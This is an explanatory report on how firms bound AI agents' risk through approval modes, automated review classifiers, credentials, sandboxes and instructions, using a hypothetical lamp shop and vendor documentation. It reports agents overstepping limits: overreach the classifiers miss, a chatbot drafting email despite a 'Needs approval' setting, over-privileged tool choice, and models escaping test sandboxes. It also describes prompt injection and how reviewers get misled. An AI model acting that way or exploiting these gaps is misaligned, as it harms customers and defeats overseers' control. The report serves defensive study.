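# How firms set the risk tolerance of their AI agents through permissions, credentials, spending limits and instructions

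## What does it mean for a firm to set an AI agent's tolerance for risk?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, change files, send messages or spend money over many steps, whereas a chatbot only gives a person text to act on. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a study in law and economics, likens language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. It borrows an example in which a person may ask an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Whoever assigns a task like that also sets, knowingly or not, how much the agent may put at risk. Firms do this mostly by choosing which actions need a person's approval, which accounts the agent can use, how much it may spend and what its instructions say.

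An AI agent works in a loop. The agent software sends the model a task, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and the model replies with text. When the next step needs a tool, the reply gives the tool's name and the values to fill in, in a fixed format, such as "refund, order 4417, $40". The software checks that request against its rules, carries it out or refuses it, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it. Because the model only produces requests and other software turns them into actions, any hard limit on the agent has to apply after the model makes a request and before the request takes effect.

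The vendor builds the agent software and sells it with default settings. The operator is the firm that deploys the agent and is responsible for its settings. The user, often an employee of the operator, gives the agent tasks and answers its requests for permission. In a small business, the operator and the user may be the same person.

A vendor can't set every limit in advance, because the right limits depend on who is using the agent and for what. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that blocks passport details from going to any website except a recognised airline's. This rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants the details sent.

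### Risk appetite and risk attitude

Risk managers had terms for this before AI agents existed. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk appetite as the broad types and amount of risk that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of the organisation's objectives and value. Risk tolerance is the more specific level of risk that managers accept within that appetite, ideally stated in measurable terms. In one of the guide's examples, the leaders of a global retailer express their appetite by declaring that disruptions to customer-facing websites must be kept to a minimum. The matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers.

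The people who run the systems then turn the tolerance into controls. They estimate the exposure from each risk, for instance by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, and compare it with the tolerance. If the exposure is too high, they can add safeguards, pass some of the cost to an insurer or contractor, ask managers to revisit the tolerance, or avoid the risk. OpenAI has published a principle of this kind for the agents it runs in-house, which says that everyday low-risk actions should proceed without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

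The definition of risk appetite doesn't require a firm to count other people's losses. Quinn and colleagues note that law and regulation can influence a tolerance, and they suggest that a firm chasing new opportunities might still refuse to accept risks to life or safety in pursuing them. But a firm could follow the whole procedure and count a stranger's loss only to the extent that it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers for the firm.

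Risk appetite belongs to the firm. The agent may have something related but different, which decision theorists call a risk attitude: a disposition to take or avoid gambles. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report that OpenAI funded, start from the standard formula for the expected utility of an action A:

EU(A) = Σ u(A|Sᵢ) · p(Sᵢ)

Here u is the value of the result in state Sᵢ, and p is the probability of that state. A coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Someone who cares only about expected utility has no reason to prefer either bet, while a risk-averse person will avoid the second.

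An operator can respond to the second bet by instructing the agent to be cautious, which is meant to make it dislike such bets. The operator can instead set a spending limit that prevents the agent from taking the bet, whatever its attitude to risk.

### How the firm's appetite reaches an employee, and how it reaches an agent

A new clerk on a returns desk learns how much risk the firm accepts without reading a statement of it. The clerk gets some training, and a supervisor reviews the first week's refunds. The clerk can approve a $50 refund but not a $500 one, and knows that a reckless decision could mean losing the job. Formal control systems use the same methods. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the framework that GAO, the US Congress's audit office, sets for federal managers, covers delegation of authority, staff competence and the enforcement of accountability.

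Kolt finds that the tools of agency law and economics, namely incentives, monitoring and enforcement, fit AI agents poorly. A bonus works on someone who wants money, but a model has no such interest unless its makers build one in, and an agent that cared about its own finances would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Disloyalty is also often not the problem. Kolt gives the example of a customer service agent that meets an unfamiliar case and gives wrong information about company policy, a failure of competence that no incentive would have prevented.

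AI agents are hard to supervise because they act quickly and do a lot of work, and because that work is difficult to grade. Kolt gives the example of business decisions in an online shop, where even a careful observer may not know whether a choice was sound. Dismissal is also much less effective. A firm can switch an agent off to stop further damage, but the prospect of this doesn't discipline the agent the way the prospect of being fired disciplines an employee who needs the wages.

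Kolt argues from theory, without empirical data. Models have also become much more capable since early 2025, so the point about competence is probably weaker now for routine work. The points about bonuses and dismissal don't depend on how capable the model is.

Agents come with some judgement because the vendor has trained the model. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an agent that acts as its user's proxy, copying that person's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude to risk the developer fixes or tightly constrains. A small firm that buys a finished product gets something closer to the tool. It can't retrain the model, so it adjusts the settings around it.

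Of the ways a firm limits a clerk's risk-taking, the signing limit carries over best to an AI agent, and it becomes stronger. A clerk with a $50 limit may be able to issue a $500 refund and be deterred only by the consequences. With an agent, the operator can have the payment system reject the $500 request.

### Three kinds of setting

Some settings determine what the agent can do. They include its credentials (the keys, tokens and accounts it holds), its budget, and any sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach). The approval mode determines which actions run immediately, which need a person's consent first and which the software refuses. Instructions describe in ordinary language what the agent should prefer.

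OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between what their programming agents, Codex and Claude Code, can technically do and when the agents must stop and ask. OpenAI's guide to Codex, *Agent approvals & security*, invites customers to configure both according to their "risk tolerance".

A small, hypothetical online shop sells desk lamps at $40 each. Its agent issues refunds, edits the website and emails customers. The owner could set up the agent in either of these ways.

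| | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do | Refund existing orders, up to $50 each and $300 a day; edit a draft copy of the site; email only the customer who wrote in | Anything the owner's administrator login allows, including the live site and the full customer list |
| Must ask about | Every refund and every change to the live site | Nothing |
| Told to prefer | "If the facts are unclear, stop and ask." | "Settle complaints fast and keep customers happy." |

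On a Saturday night a customer writes that a lamp has overheated. The agent searches the order history, finds several older complaints about overheating, and concludes that the whole batch is faulty. But the older complaints are about a different model. With the permissive settings, the agent takes a few minutes to refund all 600 buyers a total of $24,000, take the product page down, and send the buyers a safety warning in a single email that shows every recipient's address to the others.

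With the cautious settings, the instruction may be enough to make the agent stop. If it isn't, each refund needs the owner's approval. If the owner is tired and approves them without reading, the daily cap blocks the eighth refund, after a loss of $280. No mass email goes out, because the agent can't send one.

In the permissive case, the shop loses $24,000 and its customers have their addresses exposed. Most owners would quickly think of capping refunds to protect their own money, but a limit on who the agent can email protects customers far more than it protects the shop. Caution can also hurt outsiders. If the batch had really been dangerous, the permissive agent would have warned 600 people on Saturday night. With the cautious agent, they would have kept their lamps plugged in until somebody looked at the queue.

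### Limits that hold and limits that depend on the model

The refund cap works even if the model has misread everything, because the payment system checks the amount and rejects any request over the cap. A permission prompt, in which the agent software asks a person to allow or refuse one action, also works independently of the model, because the software holds the action until the person answers. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that written instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what the program allows. When OpenAI's Codex runs on a customer's own machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox.

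Nothing outside the model enforces an instruction. It enters the model as text, alongside the customer's email and any web pages the agent has read, and the model has to work out which of these to follow. If the email contains the sentence "the owner has already approved refunds for this batch", only the model's judgement can prevent a refund request. Security researchers call text planted for this purpose a prompt injection. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and classified the ways of enforcing a user's policy. At one end, the agent complies as best it can, with no known mechanism to enforce the policy. Further along, a second model judges each action, ordinary code checks it, or a person decides in real time.

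Limits enforced outside the model can still fail. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a command by its wording can miss the same program launched in another form, and recommends a sandbox for restrictions that shouldn't depend on wording. An approval prompt guarantees that the agent pauses, but not that the person answering makes a good decision. In automated review, a second model judges risky actions in place of a person. The software still blocks what the reviewer rejects, but a model is again deciding which actions to allow.

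The label on a setting can also mislead. When Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its permission was set to "Needs approval". The chatbot said it had inferred permission from their request. This was only a draft, and a small hands-on test of closed software gives little evidence of how often such things happen, but an operator who relied on the label would have wrongly expected the chatbot to ask first.

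### Risk that nobody chose

An operator can set an agent's exposure to risk without making any decision, by leaving the default settings in place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file write and shell command. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode, the company's name for automated review. Later versions extended this default to interactive sessions on every plan.

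Operators who had picked another mode kept it, though on some plans they saw a one-time prompt offering to change it. Those who had never opened the settings moved from human review to review by a model and saw an on-screen notice the first time. Anthropic kept manual approval as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, so the switch may not have raised anyone's risk, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding. Either way, the vendor made the choice for any operator who left the setting alone. OpenAI also chose defaults for Codex. On a customer's own machine, it starts with network access off and can write only in the active workspace. So two firms with the same appetite for risk can run different risks because they bought different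 products. Quinn and colleagues want firms to communicate the risks they have accepted, including those accepted only implicitly, but firms can easily leave out the risks of a default that nobody has looked at.

Permissive settings save the lamp seller hours of clicking every week, and in most weeks nothing goes wrong. When something does, the owner pays for the refunds, but the customers bear the harm from their leaked addresses. The owner notices the saved time immediately and may never hear about some of the harm. When do operators choose permissive settings whose rare harms fall on other people, and how often do they make a choice at all?

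## How do approval modes decide which actions run without a person's consent?

A lamp seller can reduce the number of permission prompts in several ways, which differ greatly in which actions they allow without asking. In Claude Code, the approval mode sets the baseline for a session, and the operator's own rules loosen or tighten it for particular actions. The table, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, runs from strictest to loosest.

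| Mode | Runs without a person's consent | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions that match an allow rule | The software refuses it |
| Manual | Reading, and actions that match an allow rule | The software prompts the user |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands inside the project | The software prompts the user |
| Auto | Also anything that a second model approves | The second model blocks it |
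| Bypass | Almost everything | The software prompts for or refuses a few extreme actions |

Despite its name, "Don't ask" is the strictest mode, because the software blocks any action that would otherwise need a prompt. It suits scheduled jobs, where nobody is present to answer. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits to the project until the user approves the plan. That one approval then covers a series of actions.

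### From single prompts to standing rules

In Manual mode, the agent often asks to run a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer to run a program. The prompt shows the command, and the user can allow it once, allow it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse.

A user who picks "don't ask again" for a command creates an allow rule, which lets a named kind of action run without a prompt. The software saves the rule and, as Anthropic explains, applies it in later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so one click can still let commands run months later. Permission to modify files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.

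Operators can also write their own rules. A deny rule blocks an action, and an ask rule forces a prompt. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode.

Allow rules for shell commands match a command's text. The rule `npm test` matches only that exact command, which runs a project's tests. An asterisk stands for any text, so `git log *` lets the agent view the project's history in any format, while `git *` lets it run any command in the version-control program, including those that can overwrite a colleague's work.

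Suppose the lamp shop's agent keeps asking to run a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of the website's code. A rule that allows the formatter permits little else. Later the agent asks to run a short Python script that updates prices, and the owner allows every command that begins with `python`. Python is a general-purpose programming language, and the agent writes the scripts. Its next script might update another price, delete the order records or email every customer, and the rule would allow it. In practice the owner has permitted anything that the agent's accounts and the computer allow.

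Anthropic treats rules of this kind as essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such rules, allowing all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with no checks.

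### How Claude Code's automated review works

In auto mode, the model that answers in place of the user is called the classifier. Anthropic described the original design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and has revised parts of it since. Each action now goes through these steps:

1. The software applies the operator's own rules. It refuses, prompts or runs the action if a deny, ask or narrow allow rule covers it. It suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as any Python command, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode.
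2. Actions that change nothing, or that the user can easily undo, mostly run without review. The March design had a fixed list of safe tools, such as file reading and text search. The agent can also edit files inside the project, because version control lets the user inspect those edits afterwards. Edits to a few protected files, including the agent's own settings, still go to the classifier.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, tasks handed to other agents and changes outside the project.
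4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software pauses auto mode and starts prompting the user again.

Operators can't change the two limits in the last step. In March, if a run reached either limit and nobody was there to answer the prompt, the software ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the software now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

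The classifier works in two stages to save time and computing costs. The first is a quick filter that outputs yes or no as a single token (a word or part of a word) and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass this filter, as most do, run immediately. When the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding whether to block it.

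Anthropic withholds much of the session from the classifier. In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its actual commands and requests). The software removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", couldn't influence the verdict. It also removed the results of tool calls, because an attacker would plant instructions in files and web pages. If a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives that request without the page's text, along with messages in which the user never asked for it.

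With this protection, however, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic tested two other designs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for or authorised. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

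Anthropic has since begun giving the classifier the project's standing instructions as well, so a line such as "never force push" (never overwrite the project's shared history) guides both the agent and the classifier. The software now also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

A separate scanner checks the material the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. When the agent hands work to another agent, the classifier checks the task before the work starts, each action the second agent takes, and the finished work.

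### What the classifier blocks, and who can change it

The March version had more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on untrusted material, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The current list is much longer and includes mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, merging code that no human has approved, and deleting every file that matches a pattern from a folder that other programs share.

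Several of these rules protect people other than the user. One stops the agent from posting an email address from live data in a bug report unless the user names both the address and the recipient. Another stops it from making changes on a shared computing cluster that affect other people's jobs. These rules apply by default, even if the operator never considers outsiders.

The operator can edit all of it. The rules are sentences in ordinary language, and Anthropic sorts them into four lists:

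- **Environment** describes which repositories, storage and internet domains the firm trusts. By default the classifier trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already linked to it.
- **Soft denials** block an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for it.
- **Allowed exceptions** permit routine actions that a soft denial would otherwise catch.
- **Hard denials** block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

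To carry out an action on the hard-denial list, a person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A user can override a soft denial by asking for the specific action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force push, normally just that one, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". These limits can be lost when the software condenses earlier messages to save space in a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that has to hold.

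These lists are easy to get wrong. If an operator adds a rule to a list but leaves out the marker that keeps the defaults, the new list replaces the defaults. A firm that adds one soft denial could therefore lose the built-in protection against force pushes and changes to live systems. An individual developer's exception can also override a soft denial set by the organisation. Administrators who want a firm limit need a deny rule in their centrally controlled settings, which the software applies before the classifier runs.

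Narrow allow rules carry a smaller risk. The software runs matching commands without review, so a command can run with a harmful option that the rule's writer didn't anticipate. An operator can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier regardless of allow rules, but each check adds a short wait.

### Two kinds of mistake

In its March 2026 tests, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions (false positives) using 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured how often the classifier let dangerous actions through (false negatives) using 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

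| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus step-by-step check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The lower row describes the product as Anthropic shipped it. This version blocked about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 overreaching ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated the request as permission for a force push.

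The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases. If they were a random sample, the plausible range would be about 9% to 30%. But they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, although 17% is an unflattering result.

The two rows show what a threshold does. The extra check cut needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, and more than doubled the share of overreach that got through. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common overreach is and how much each mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of actions that overreach, *M* the cost of missing one, and *B* the cost of one needless block. The extra check is worth having if

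(0.17 − 0.066) · *q* · *M* < (0.085 − 0.004) · (1 − *q*) · *B*

If one action in a thousand overreaches, the check is worth running as long as a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. If one in a hundred does, the limit falls to about 77 times. Anthropic's tests don't show *q*, the share of actions that overreach, because the 52 cases were collected separately from the ordinary traffic.

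Anthropic says that a needless block usually leads to one retry, but each one also counts towards the limit of 20 blocks per session, so *B* is larger than a single retry would suggest. If 8.5% of ordinary actions were needlessly blocked, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 of them and the prompts would return. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Much of the case for the looser threshold is that the stricter one would soon have the user approving actions by hand again.

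*M* depends on whose losses the operator counts. If the lamp shop ignores the harm that leaked addresses do to its customers, a threshold that makes sense for the shop can be too loose once everyone's losses are counted.

Anthropic chose this threshold, and the operator cannot adjust it directly. Editing the rules has an indirect effect, because each added exception reduces needless blocks but makes it more likely that an action that should have been blocked will run. Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, and as arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approved every action, though its later tests favoured auto mode over typical manual review.

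The March figures come from an older version of the classifier. Claude Sonnet 5 has since replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier's default model, and the hard denials and the checks on unsaved work came after the tests. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

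The 7% figure isn't an update of the 17% figure, because the attacks were artificial and deliberately malicious. Not every revision has made the classifier stricter. The March rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but today's defaults allow it. An operator who never changed the settings has therefore had both tighter and looser limits within the same year.

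### Bypass mode

In bypass mode, the software runs actions without prompting the user or having a second model review them. Anthropic warns that this mode gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and recommends it only in an isolated environment, such as a container without internet access. The first time someone starts an interactive session with the mode enabled, the software shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Once they accept, the dialog doesn't appear in later sessions.

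Even in this mode, deny and ask rules still apply, and the software asks for approval before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home directory or another critical folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the command. Recent versions let users switch off this deletion check, but administrators can disable the mode for their organisation.

Bypass mode skips the classifier that checks actions in auto mode. This avoids delays and needless blocks, but also lets through every mistake the classifier would have caught. The damage those mistakes cause depends almost entirely on what the agent can access.

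### Codex and Qoder

In OpenAI's Codex, the limits of the sandbox determine when the agent must ask for approval. The agent can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere or using the network. By default, the request goes to the user, according to OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026.

In Codex, the operator chooses an approval policy separately from the sandbox, and the combination determines how much risk the agent can take. Under the "never" policy, Codex doesn't ask for approval. In a read-only sandbox, the agent can then only look at files. With full access, the same policy is equivalent to Claude Code's bypass mode.

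OpenAI has also reduced the number of options. Codex used to have a policy called "untrusted", which prompted the user before running any command outside a trusted set. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party guide, reports that OpenAI had retired this policy and removed a shortcut called "full-auto" by the end of August 2026. By default, Codex could still write inside the project with the network blocked. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), an engineering article that OpenAI published in November, describes the same basic arrangement, in which Codex runs commands within file and network limits that the customer controls.

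Codex also has automated review, called Auto-review, which users had to turn on as of mid-2026. When it is on, a separate agent handles the requests that would have gone to the user. It assesses how risky each action is and whether the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need enough evidence that the user wanted them, and critical actions are denied. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

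Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. With manual approval, someone would have been interrupted for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

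In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and missed 9.7%. That miss rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic tested different cases, taken from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect a system of this kind to offer guarantees.

Codex's reviewer never checks a command that stays inside the sandbox, even one that wrecks the project. Codex relies on the operating system to contain the damage. Claude Code's classifier checks most shell commands inside the project, but auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, so a command approved by mistake can affect anything the user's account can reach. Operators can run Claude Code with both the classifier and a sandbox.

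Firms can rewrite part of Codex's review policy, and an administrator's version takes precedence over an individual's. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, advises customers to copy the entire default policy before adapting it to their "risk profile". As with Claude Code's lists, a firm that writes its policy from scratch may leave out protections by oversight.

Qoder's command-line programming agent, a smaller product, offers similar choices. Its documentation describes a manual mode, an accept-edits mode, a classifier, and a bypass mode nicknamed "yolo" that administrators can disable. The operator guides the classifier with instructions in plain language. A sample configuration allows "creating or editing test files" and discourages deleting files outside the test folder. If a helper agent requests bypass mode when an administrator has disabled it, the helper gets accept-edits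 mode instead.

### Constant prompts or opaque review

Michael and Roesner looked at whether users have better options than these. From a pool of 30 proposed systems, they chose the 21 that described a concrete way for individual users to set permissions. They also looked at five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

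The commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a model decide while giving the user little information or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, had no permission settings for that browser and accessed Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required.

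Codex was clearer because it had a visible switch for Auto-review, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. A user couldn't, for example, leave file changes to Auto-review and keep personal control over email. In Claude Cowork, a user who had let the agent delete files in a folder couldn't revoke that permission for the session within the app.

The 21 research proposals offer other ways to set and enforce permissions. Twelve reduce the effort of setting permissions, for instance by letting people write them in ordinary language or by predicting them from the task. Eleven express permissions in a precise formal language. Twelve enforce permissions through ordinary code or by asking the user, rather than leaving the decision to a model. Two of the systems turn a user's answer into a rule that ordinary code applies to later requests.

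None of the 21 combines all three qualities, although five pair low effort with enforcement that doesn't depend on a model. Most of the 21 were still preprints, and only six clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial products allow. So Michael and Roesner have found a gap in the market, but vendors don't yet have a finished design to adopt.

The trials show which controls a user could find in mid-2026, but vendors change these products often. Claude Code wasn't among the five, and its auto mode is only partly "opaque". An operator can print every rule the classifier uses, edit the rules and, in most sessions, see which one led to a block. But a model still interprets both the rules and the user's consent, so even an operator who has read every rule can't be sure what it will decide.

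## How do credentials, sandboxes and spending limits bound the damage an agent can do?

An agent can do only what its accounts and environment allow, whether a person, a rule or a second model approves its actions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this the agent's effective authority. It covers every operation that the agent can bring about on any resource, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach.

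Suppose the lamp seller's agent has instructions to handle refunds and runs on a laptop where the owner is logged in to the bookkeeping service. The agent can then change the books too, although none of its settings cover bookkeeping. It needs both a working login and a network route to the service, so the owner can prevent this by removing either one.

Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. A user connects a coding agent with an older type of access token, which works like a password. The agent can then use about 40 tools in every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open bug reports in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools. A newer type of token with narrower permissions would fit that task, but the user might next ask the agent to fix a bug, which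 requires permission to write.

Permissions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. If an agent can read private files, read text written by strangers and send data out, a prompt injection could make it leak the files. In one guideline, Meta therefore advises against giving an agent all three abilities in the same session.

### Least privilege

The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It says that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, applies the principle to each task separately, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

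*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a firm can apply the principle. The lamp shop's owner could leave the bulk email tool off the agent's list and allow the refund tool only when the current step calls for a refund. The payment system could accept only a $40 refund to the card that paid for order 4417. A search could return that order without the rest of the customer list, and a helper agent that drafts replies could work without access to payments.

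Credentials can also be set to expire, so that a thief who later finds one in an old log can't use it. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance co-written with security agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

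Firms can also keep a credential, such as an API key, away from the model. To issue a refund, for example, the agent sends a request to a separate service that holds the key. The service checks the request, adds the key and passes it on. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) finds that security guidance converges on this separation. A planted instruction then can't make the agent reveal the key, though it may still make the agent request something the service allows.

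In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), independent researcher Noyan tested how much narrower access reduces an agent's exposure, using a fictional company with six departments, 15 permissions and 600 tasks. Noyan weighted each permission by its danger and compared restricted agents with one that held all 15. Restricting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small model that read each task and granted only the permissions the task seemed to need raised the reduction to 84.4%.

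However, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that this should happen in fewer than 10% of tasks for a system to be deployable. The 84.4% therefore includes some access that the agents needed. The model can also grant too much access if an attacker can influence the task description. On this evidence, access by task is much tighter than access by job role, but it would leave a firm with a lot of stalled work.

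### Why agents end up with more access than they need

Broad access is usually the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes three ways agents get it. People share their passwords with agents. Developers who run an agent on their own computer often use their own user account, so the agent can do whatever they can do and its actions look like theirs. Teams also connect agents to outside services with long-lived keys, which often cover everything the service offers and work for anyone who obtains them.

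Many of those keys lie in files that the agent, and sometimes the public, can read. For *The New .env*, the security company Radware collected about 100,000 files of standing instructions for agents from public GitHub projects. It found about 100 high-value credentials and 300 weaker ones, such as passwords for test systems. In the worst-affected file type, 0.7% of files held a real credential, and about three-quarters of those were the weaker kind.

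Of the keys that Radware could test safely, 60% still worked. People had typed most of them into files to get a tool running and then left them there. Radware sells protection against such leaks, but it describes its method in detail and checked the findings by hand. Any single file is unlikely to contain a leaked key, though the search did not cover private projects, where people may be less careful.

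There is weaker evidence on how many firms give agents too much access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* reports a 2026 survey in which 74% of organisations said that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 52% said that agents inherit access meant for people or other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 43% used shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents act under a person's identity and 36% gave agents dedicated identities. Some firms did more than one of these.

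The survey covered a little over 200 organisations and measured opinions, and the security vendor Aembit, which took part in it, has a commercial interest in the problem. Academic measurements of older software support the survey's findings. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Those workflows were scripts that did the same thing each time, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps and so is more likely to use a permission that nobody expected it to need.

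Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often models use a more powerful tool than they need. They built 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, all sufficient for the job. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

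Errors made agents more likely to choose powerful tools. When the researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as a dropped connection, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Vendors have since released newer models, which may behave better.

Stating each tool's privilege in its description cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points on the same 544 tasks, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). But a label, like an instruction, can't stop the model from choosing a powerful tool.

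### What a sandbox adds

Credentials determine what an agent may do on systems that check identity, while a sandbox limits what it can reach on the computer where it runs. If the lamp shop's agent runs a faulty clean-up command inside a sandbox that contains only a copy of the website, the command can delete that copy but nothing else on the owner's laptop.

A sandbox does little to protect a remote system that the agent can log in to. If the owner puts the administrator key for the shop's sales platform inside the sandbox and allows connections to that platform, the agent can delete every customer record without leaving the sandbox. A network rule that permits only the sales platform would stop the agent from sending the customer list to an unknown website, but to protect the records from deletion, the owner needs to give the agent a key with fewer permissions.

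The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise firms to put high-risk agents in separate areas and deny them write access to logs. Without the logs, a firm may be unable to find out what the agent changed. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has broad write access to company devices. An employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

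*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that cloud platforms should supply isolated environments and that the firms deploying agents should configure the limits. Mistakes in that configuration can undo the protection. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that models at several AI companies got out of test sandboxes in mid-2026, in several cases through an unintended internet connection or configuration error.

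### Spending limits

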